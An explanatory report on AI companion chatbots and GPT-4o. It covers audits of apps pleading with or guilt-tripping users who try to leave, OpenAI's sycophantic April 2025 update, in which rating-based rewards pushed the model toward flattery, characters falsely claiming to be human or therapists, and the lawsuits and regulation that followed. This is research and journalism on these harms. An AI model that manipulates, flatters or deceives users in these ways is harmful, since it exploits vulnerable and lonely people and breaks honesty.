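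Humanlike design accounted for another 171 observations, most often in Paradot (58) and Replika (51). The largest group, 61, implied that the character had feelings, desires or bodily states. At least 67 of the 171 came from the interface, not the model's text. A language model might produce a needy sentence by accident, but interface features are designed, such as the diary Replika's character keeps of what it "did" while the user was away.

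The apps also used humanlike traits commercially. Replika showed the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion appeared happy when the user bought something for it. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave a daily reward for logging in and let users raise the "level" of a relationship. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and spread the controls for stopping them across at least four settings. The researchers found it unclear how to unsubscribe on every app except Nomi.

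Near the end, the tester told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's answered, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked why the user would do such a thing, and Replika's asked for a reason. HiWaifu's gave a slightly guilt-inducing reply but walked away. Paradot's sent a picture of itself with a blank expression and no text. These are single replies, so they don't show how often each app responds this way, but they resemble what the Harvard audit found.

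The totals also can't be used as scores, because an app with more screens gives testers more to mark, and a tester who is new to an app can't see how it behaves with someone who has used it for six months.

### What benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests run on many models, now cover manipulation by chatbots. Most test how a chatbot responds when a user seeks closeness, and few test how it responds when a user wants to leave. The "user retention" prompts in *DarkBench* (2025) ask the model for friendship, such as a message from someone who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave 368 prompts to four models (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) and found that all of them reinforced companionship much more often than they kept boundaries. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*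 (2025) has a category for manipulative engagement, but it contains only 18 prompts, with a single reply to each.

Newer tests run for several turns. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user keeps deepening an attachment even when the chatbot suggests talking to real people, and the benchmark measures how far the chatbot goes along with it. This is nearly the reverse of the farewell problem, since the user is the one trying to prolong the relationship.

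*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions in 1,300 scenarios covering 13 kinds of harm, including manipulating and controlling the user. The average failure rate rose from 9.8% in one-turn conversations to 28.1% in seven-turn ones. Averaged over all conversation lengths, the models' failure rates ranged from 3.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Alibaba's older Qwen3-32B. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so ordinary users would see fewer.

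The five safest models still failed more often on manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user (9.5%) than on the other harms (6.4%). Liao and colleagues give no separate score for goodbyes, so their results can't show whether newer models have become better at letting people leave. The results do show that audits limited to one reply can miss later failures, since only 16% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong had done so by the chatbot's first message. A companion that accepts the first goodbye and pleads after the second would have passed the Harvard audit.

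## GPT-4o, a general assistant that users became attached to

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and became the default model in ChatGPT, a product for homework, code and letters. OpenAI did not market GPT-4o as a companion, but posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to increase on Reddit's ChatGPT forum almost as soon as the model launched. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI has published an account of its mistakes and reporters have interviewed dozens of its employees.

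### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it said the idea "has potential".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the primary signal that had kept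 sycophancy in check, although each change had looked like an improvement when tested alone.

A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer about the cereal café scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a weight of w and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are:

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

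flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

When w exceeds one third, the flattering answer scores higher overall, even though the honest answer still has the better primary score.

OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Results looked good on fixed tests of mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. In A/B tests, the small group of customers who tried the new version liked it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the customers had responded well.

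The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this fault because they relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on ratings. A model that has learned to please users will do well on these measures. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues found that their model gave bad advice only to the 2% of users who rewarded it.

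OpenAI changed the chatbot's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

### How much usage figures counted

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, The New York Times, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important yardstick.

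OpenAI had tested several candidates for the April update on customers. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave too much praise, but the company released it.

The two accounts differ on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Perhaps nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection. Even by the company's account, though, managers chose to follow a favourable user metric over a warning from experts.

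OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rates can reflect usefulness, but they also rose with HH, an update that OpenAI decided within days had been a mistake.

The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Such reporting can't establish how common these crises are, or how many would have happened without a chatbot.

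In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI employees argued over whether that was safe for emotionally vulnerable people. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

### Withdrawal, return and retirement

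In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. They said GPT-5 was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It might have expected the protest, because some ChatGPT users it surveyed in November 2024 had reported distress at changes in the chatbot's voice or personality. Heavy users reported slightly more distress.

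OpenAI then analysed a sample of conversations held after the release of GPT-5. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It argued that newer models now had better personalities and more settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Thousands of people signed an unsuccessful online petition to keep it.

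The 0.1% figure makes the remaining group look smaller than it was. Only paying customers, a small minority of ChatGPT's users, could still choose GPT-4o, so the share among them was much higher. And 0.1% of all users could be as many as 800,000 people, depending on whether OpenAI counted daily or weekly users. That is still a small minority, and keeping an old model running costs money. But the figure doesn't measure how much the model mattered to its remaining users, who were presumably the most attached to it.

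### A trial with 981 people

In autumn 2024, months before the sycophantic update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results. Participants received ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and agreed to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

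The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a "neutral" voice instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: anything the participant liked, a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or a non-personal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). That made nine groups of about 109 people.

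Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. The table shows the main differences between groups at the end of the study, adjusted for people's earlier scores and how long they used the chatbot.

| Comparison | Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use (1 to 5) |
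|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics against open-ended | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

All of these are statistically significant but small, the largest being about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers had expected a more humanlike voice to make people more dependent, but at average levels of use, people who talked to one were slightly less dependent than people who typed.

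Part of the explanation is that the text version was also humanlike. It was ordinary ChatGPT, and automated classifiers found empathetic language in 47% of its messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Participants also told it more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than talking. The trial therefore compared three humanlike chatbots and can't show what would happen with one that had few humanlike traits.

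The adjustment for time matters too, because the researchers did not assign how long people chatted. On average, people spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The gap between text and voice may only reflect that talking is slower than typing and reading. The 11% gap between the two voices is harder to explain that way, and suggests that a warmer manner keeps people talking a little longer. If longer use is harmful, comparing people who spent equal time leaves out the harm that an engaging voice would cause by lengthening their conversations. This is how a company's interest in engagement would be most likely to hurt users.

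The advantage of voice shrank among people who used the chatbot more each day. With the neutral voice it reversed, and heavy users had less contact with other people and more problematic use than heavy users of text. A cold manner is evidently not a safe default. The neutral voice failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the engaging voice. However, classifiers flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring signs that a user was uncomfortable or wanted space, compared with 3% of the text version's.

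Half the voices sounded male and half female. People who got a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier by about 0.17 points and more dependent by about 0.16, which are larger effects than those in the table. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they tested many personal characteristics, and some would probably reach significance by chance. But they assigned the voices at random, so this result is harder to dismiss than the other exploratory ones.

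Participants' average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did their contact with other people. The trial could not establish whether ChatGPT caused these changes, because it had no group that went without a chatbot, and holidays or the season could also explain them. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

### What heavy use does and does not explain

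The trial's strongest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more were worse off on all four measures. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in ordinary use. They ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them, and collected 4,076 survey replies. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

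Emotional conversation was very unevenly spread. Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most almost never showed a given sign of it, such as seeking support or expressing affection. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The chatbot called power users by pet names more than twice as often as other users. Over the three-month study, most power users stayed the same or became less emotional with the chatbot, while a small group became more so.

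Nobody in either study was made to use the chatbot heavily, so the results don't establish that heavy use makes people lonely and dependent. In the trial, people who had less contact with others at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more lost more contact by the end (−0.22). Yet the people who started with the least contact tended to gain some, probably because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when people are measured again.

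Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely or sociable people were at the start, and the link with heavy use remained. That rules out the simplest alternative, that lonely people just chat more, but not the possibility that something else changed during the month. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT, with neither causing the other. The link is also modest. With a correlation of −0.22, time with the chatbot accounts for about 5% of the variation in how people's social contact changed.

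The two studies show how raw usage data can mislead. In ordinary use, most signs of emotional conversation were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. That difference largely disappeared when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation choose voice, rather than voice making people emotional. The same could be true of heavy use, and only an experiment that varied the amount of use could settle it. That experiment would also need to include much heavier users than the trial did. The trial's participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, while some of the people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

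### The lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), calls it the first wrongful-death suit against the company. They allege that GPT-4o cultivated a psychological dependence in their son, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the update's new reward signal cannot explain any part GPT-4o played in his death.

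Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. In February 2026, the month OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o, a San Francisco court began handling twelve cases together, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

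A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. If ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families would generally have to show that the company was negligent. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether the stricter rule will apply. The families argue that OpenAI chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a design defect. If a court agreed, humanlike traits could become a legal risk for every chatbot company, which would do more to offset the rewards of engagement than any voluntary promise.

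OpenAI also faces cases elsewhere. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits on 14 October, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

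One of the newest San Francisco cases suggests that retiring GPT-4o did not end the problem. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas unprompted and romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are one side's claims, but if they are right, a newer and supposedly less sycophantic model could still draw in a vulnerable teenager by adopting a role.

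### Leaving the choice to users

OpenAI could not have pleased everyone, because some people valued GPT-4o's warmth and grieved when it was withdrawn, while others came to harm while using a chatbot that agreed with whatever they believed. The same person may belong to both groups, since someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot is likely to resist losing it. Complaints about a withdrawal are therefore good evidence that it hurt users, but not that the model was good for them.

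OpenAI has responded by letting users adjust the chatbot themselves. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, the company argued that no single default could suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. By late 2025 users could pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

Letting users adjust a chatbot's warmth is a sensible way to handle differences in taste. Most people who like a friendly tone come to no harm from it, and the trial gives no reason to force a distant manner on them. It protects people less well, because those most at risk may be among the most likely to turn the warmth up. In the trial, participants who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent on it and had less contact with people, though the cause could run either way. Settings would work better if warmth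 and agreement were fully separate, so that a friendly chatbot could still tell someone they were wrong. Experiments on training models to be warm suggest that the two are hard to separate.

Commercial pressure also affects the company's defaults. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. ChatGPT has since begun showing ads, which adds to that pressure.

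The same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax its restrictions, including its ban on erotic conversations for adults. In January 2026 the company was still working on a version for over-18s, and had introduced software in most countries to estimate whether a user is a minor. Age checks may keep children away from sexual content, but they don't protect adults who become dependent on a chatbot. When the MIT lab tested GPT-5 in simulated mental health crises, it responded considerably better than GPT-4o, but still poorly to people who said they felt addicted to chatbots.

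## Replika and Character.AI before regulators and courts

Replika and Character.AI sell little besides companionship. Most people came to ChatGPT for other reasons, so OpenAI could retire GPT-4o and keep nearly all its customers. Replika, launched in 2017 by the San Francisco company Luka, gives each user one companion to name and shape. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and hosts millions of characters, most of them written by users. Both apps pressured departing users in the Harvard audit of goodbyes, and both have come before regulators. Italy's data protection authority made formal findings against Luka. The best-known American cases have produced allegations, one preliminary ruling and a group of settlements, none of which establishes that either company broke the law.

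### What Replika's subscribers paid for

Replika let people chat with an AI friend for free. In early 2023, a subscription costing about $70 a year could turn the friend into a romantic partner that also engaged in sexual role-play. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, object to advertisements that Luka, Replika's developer, aimed at lonely men and at people who had suffered childhood trauma.

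Offering Replika as a friend for free and as a romantic partner for a fee is risky, because a flirtatious message to a free user also advertises the paid version. Muldoon and Parke cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika characters bringing up sex uninvited and ignoring requests to stop. It isn't possible to tell from reviews how common this was, and it could have happened without anyone at Luka planning it. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Italian authority's decision on Replika, Luka refined its model using snippets of conversation and users' reactions, such as "love" or "offensive". If subscribers reacted warmly to erotic messages, the model may have learned to send such messages to people who only wanted a friend.

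### The removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023 Luka abruptly stopped Replika's characters from engaging in erotic role-play. Companions that had been passionate the week before now changed the subject, and many users experienced this as a rejection or a death. Muldoon and Parke recount that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post suicide prevention information.

*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users felt their companion had lost its identity after the update. Those who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. In further work, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

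Luka soon restored the feature for existing customers. In a letter to the Italian authority dated 31 March 2023, it listed the same policy among its safety measures, saying that only people active on 1 February could have sexual conversations. The cut-off date makes sense as a way to placate customers, but less sense as a way to protect children. Before February, the app had asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Luka added its new age check to the registration pages, which existing users had already passed, so children who joined before February may have kept access that adults who joined later were denied.

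Like the later withdrawal of GPT-4o, the change hurt people by taking away something they had become attached to. A limit on humanlike traits does less damage if it applies before people have formed relationships that depend on those traits.

### Italy's order and fine

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Luka blocked the app there. In June the Garante suspended the order on conditions that included an age check, a clearer privacy policy and a way to report inappropriate replies.

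While negotiating its return to Italy, Luka offered to remove sexual conversation there and run two versions of the app, a free one and a paid one with romantic content. It argued that asking for a payment card would further check users' ages. The argument is reasonable because few young children have cards, but the plan would also have let Luka present its main way of making money as a safety measure.

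The Garante's final decision, dated 10 April 2025, found three main violations as of the date of the original order. Luka had not properly identified its legal grounds for using people's data. Its privacy policy was inadequate, in part because it mentioned a minimum age of 13 without making clear that the service was for adults only. Luka also had no means of checking age, even when users said they were children. The authority did not uphold a further charge about children's consent to the use of their data, reasoning that the rules on such consent did not apply because Luka did not offer the service to children.

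The authority also tested the age check Luka had since built and found it easy to bypass. A user the app had rejected could open a private browser window and register with a different email address and date of birth. A child who had lied about their age at registration could later enter their real date of birth in the profile and keep the account. The app asked users to confirm their age only if they said unambiguously that they were under 18, and it accepted their answer without verifying it.

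On 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine in a press release titled *AI* and ordered Luka to correct the remaining faults. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains its model. Luka appealed, and there appears to have been no ruling. The fine equals roughly 80,000 annual subscriptions at the 2023 price, a serious sum for a small company.

None of the violations concerned emotional dependence, the chatbot's claims to have feelings, or the sale of romance. The Garante mentioned reports of self-harm, but as evidence of how serious the failures on age and data were. With a sound age check and a complete privacy policy, Replika could have complied with the decision and still told every adult customer that it loved them.

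### The American complaint about Replika

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises the allegations, some of which concern the advertisements and others the app itself.

The groups allege that Luka's advertisements misstated scientific research, promised mental health benefits without clinical evidence, and carried testimonials from people who did not exist. Some of these testimonials allegedly used real people's social media handles to look genuine. According to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), the groups also allege that characters sent blurred "romantic" images that led to an upgrade offer when tapped, and that characters suggested upgrading at emotionally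 or sexually charged moments. Luka did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

The claims about advertising fit existing law better than the argument about dependence does. A fake testimonial is deceptive whatever the product, and investigators can check whether the person exists. To act on the argument about dependence, the FTC would have to decide when a pleasing design becomes an unfair one. Andrew Ferguson, who had just become the agency's chairman, had expressed doubts about that kind of judgment, writing in a 2024 statement on targeted advertising that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". The blurred image falls somewhere between the two, because it is an ordinary sales trick that works only on someone who already cares about the character. The FTC is not known to have acted on the complaint.

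### Characters, disclaimers and therapists on Character.AI

On Character.AI, a user creates a character by giving it a name, a picture, a greeting and a written description, often with sample dialogue. The company's language model is given this text before each reply and generates the reply in character. If the creator makes the character public, anyone can talk to it. The company therefore gets many characters without paying for them, and it can say that users chose the personalities, even though its own model generates the replies.

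In 2023 Character.AI said that its active users spent about two hours a day on the platform. The figure excludes people who tried the app briefly and left, so it overstates the average visitor's use, but it is more than twenty times the daily use in OpenAI and MIT's trial of ChatGPT.

A line above each Character.AI chat told users that everything characters said was made up. In December 2024 the company replaced it with a longer notice that the character was an AI chatbot and not a real person, and added another warning for characters with names such as "therapist" or "doctor". The characters often contradicted these notices. If a user asked whether a character was human, it might say yes because it was playing a human role.

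A user-made Character.AI character called "Psychologist" had received 78 million messages by January 2024, according to the BBC. People can take real advice from such a character even if they know it is software. In June 2025 a coalition of more than 20 groups asked the FTC to investigate therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's platform. Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025) alleges that these characters claimed credentials and promised confidentiality "with inadequate controls and disclosures", as 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* reports. The promise of confidentiality may be more harmful than the claimed credentials, because it encourages people to confide things that the company then stores.

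### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had designed the app to seem human and to hook children, and that the character had drawn her son into a sexual relationship and failed to respond properly when he talked about suicide. She also alleged that other characters had posed as real people and therapists. Character.AI called the death tragic and promised more protection for minors, but contested the suit.

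According to The New York Times, Setzer knew that the character was not real. If that is right, a clearer notice would probably not have saved him. The rest of Garcia's complaint about the design would still apply, because it concerns how the character responded to a boy who had become attached to it.

The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's words much as it covers films and video games, and that users have a right to receive those words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She found that the companies had not adequately explained why words strung together by a language model should count as someone's expression.

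Conway also treated the app as a product for Garcia's liability claims. Garcia could sue over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of an age check, but not over the ideas or expressions in the conversations. Some humanlike traits are hard to classify this way. A typing indicator is plainly design, but "I love you, please come home" looks like expression, even though the company's training choices made such a sentence likely. A trial would have had to settle which traits were design and which were expression.

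At this point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Conway did not find that Character.AI had caused Setzer's death or that its design was defective. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, including those hearing the cases against OpenAI.

### The settlements, the age limit and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Some of those cases concerned children who had survived. The parties did not disclose the terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and this one ended the chance that an appeals court would soon rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The families may have had good reasons to accept, but the settlement set no precedent for other plaintiffs to use.

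The company had already made its largest concession on 29 October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day, the average it had once given for active users, and lowered the limit over the following weeks. Minors could still make videos and interactive stories. To identify them, the company used its own age-estimation software together with checks by an outside firm.

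This went much further than a disclaimer because it removed the continuing relationship while keeping the entertainment. It was also voluntary. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general are concerned that the limits are incomplete and that users could get around them or a future owner could reverse them. New York has since restricted humanlike chatbots for minors by law, so a new owner could not simply drop those restrictions.

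On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a sale under court supervision. It will shut the platform down if no suitable bid comes in, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports from the court papers that the company blamed its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. Running a language model for people who chat for hours is expensive, and most of them pay nothing, so the bankruptcy should not be put down simply to the lawsuits or the age limit. The platform still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the attorneys general's filing as described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

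### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* authorised staff to demand information about companies' advertising, safety and handling of data. The agency sent orders to Character.AI, Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, design and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. Luka received no order, despite the complaint eight months earlier.

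The inquiry is a study rather than a prosecution, so the FTC did not have to suspect any of the seven companies of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have released any findings.

A separate FTC investigation has attracted more attention. In September 2026 the agency confirmed that it was looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But the news reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) describe no specific conduct under examination and don't link the investigation to the companion inquiry.

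### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The case for these products is stronger than it appears from the lawsuits. Its best support is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024). De Freitas also led the audit of manipulative goodbyes, so it would be hard to call him lenient toward the industry.

In one experiment, people spent about 15 minutes on a randomly assigned activity and rated their loneliness before and after it. Chatting with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People also underestimated how much the companion would help. In another experiment, participants talked to a companion every day for a week, and loneliness fell consistently after the conversations. The chatbot's skill at conversation helped explain the drop, but whether people felt heard mattered more.

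That last result is a problem for critics who want to remove all humanlike traits from chatbots, because a chatbot has to respond with some warmth to make people feel heard. But it doesn't have to claim to have feelings or a childhood.

Some users report much larger benefits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without prompting that Replika had stopped them from thinking about or attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and included only people still using the app, so it can't show how many lives Replika saved or whether it harmed others. But if even a few of the thirty were right, a ban on such apps would do harm that nobody would see.

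Feeling less lonely after a 15-minute chat may be only a passing mood, and repeating the effect daily for a week doesn't show a lasting benefit. The experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* ran for a week at most, while the people in the lawsuits had used companions for months. The four-week trial of ChatGPT had no group without a chatbot, and the evidence over longer periods is correlational. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants strict limits on these products, calls the evidence on loneliness mixed, which seems fair for long-term effects but seems to understate the evidence for short-term ones.

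The right comparison also depends on the user. For someone housebound at two in the morning, the alternative to Replika may be YouTube or nothing, and Replika is better than either. A student who stays in to chat while friends go out gives up human company, which worked just as well in the experiment and might have led to a friendship.

### Muldoon and Parke's argument

James Muldoon and Jul Parke accept that AI companions can ease loneliness, but argue that the business depends on not easing it too much, because a company that sells relief from loneliness can profit by prolonging it. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox. Their phrase "cruel companionship" adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", which means pursuing something that promises happiness but makes it harder to reach.

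Muldoon and Parke describe three ways this happens. Constant affirmation builds an attachment that is hard to give up. The relationship is one-sided because only the user can be hurt and only the company can change the terms. Time with the companion also replaces human relationships and the practice people need to maintain them. Their argument also addresses gender and race in the kinds of characters companies choose to sell.

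The evidence for one-sided power is the strongest. Luka changed thousands of people's chatbot partners overnight, then decided which customers would get theirs back. A third party cannot alter a human partner in this way, and the users had no contractual say in either decision.

The claim about incentives is partly right. Chai and others do train their chatbots to keep people talking. But attention alone brings in very little money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions. For a user who chats for two hours a day, that gives:

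2 hours × 30 days × $0.03 = $1.80 a month

Ark thought that advertising could raise the figure fivefold, to $9. At $1.80, a devoted user who doesn't subscribe may cost the company more in computing than it earns from them, which is roughly the problem Character.AI described to the court. This narrows the argument without refuting it. Companies are under pressure to turn attachment into payment, so blurred pictures and paid romance are better evidence for the paradox than long conversations.

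Displacement is the weakest of the three. The best experiments find short-term relief, and nobody has run one long enough to show that companions leave people lonelier. Muldoon and Parke concede that the harm doesn't reach every user, but they also write that companions sustain people just enough to cope, in ways that may deepen their isolation. On that view, a study that finds relief supports the theory as much as one that finds harm. A fairer test would randomly assign lonely people to use a companion chatbot or not, follow them for a year and count how often they see friends. If those with companions saw their friends as often as the others and felt better, the theory would be wrong about most users.

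Their objection that a companion can't truly care would still apply despite that result, because it is a view about what a relationship should be. People also get comfort from novels and diaries, which don't care about them either, but diaries aren't presented as caring. The objection therefore applies most strongly to products that profess love, and much less to a kind chatbot that makes no claims about itself.

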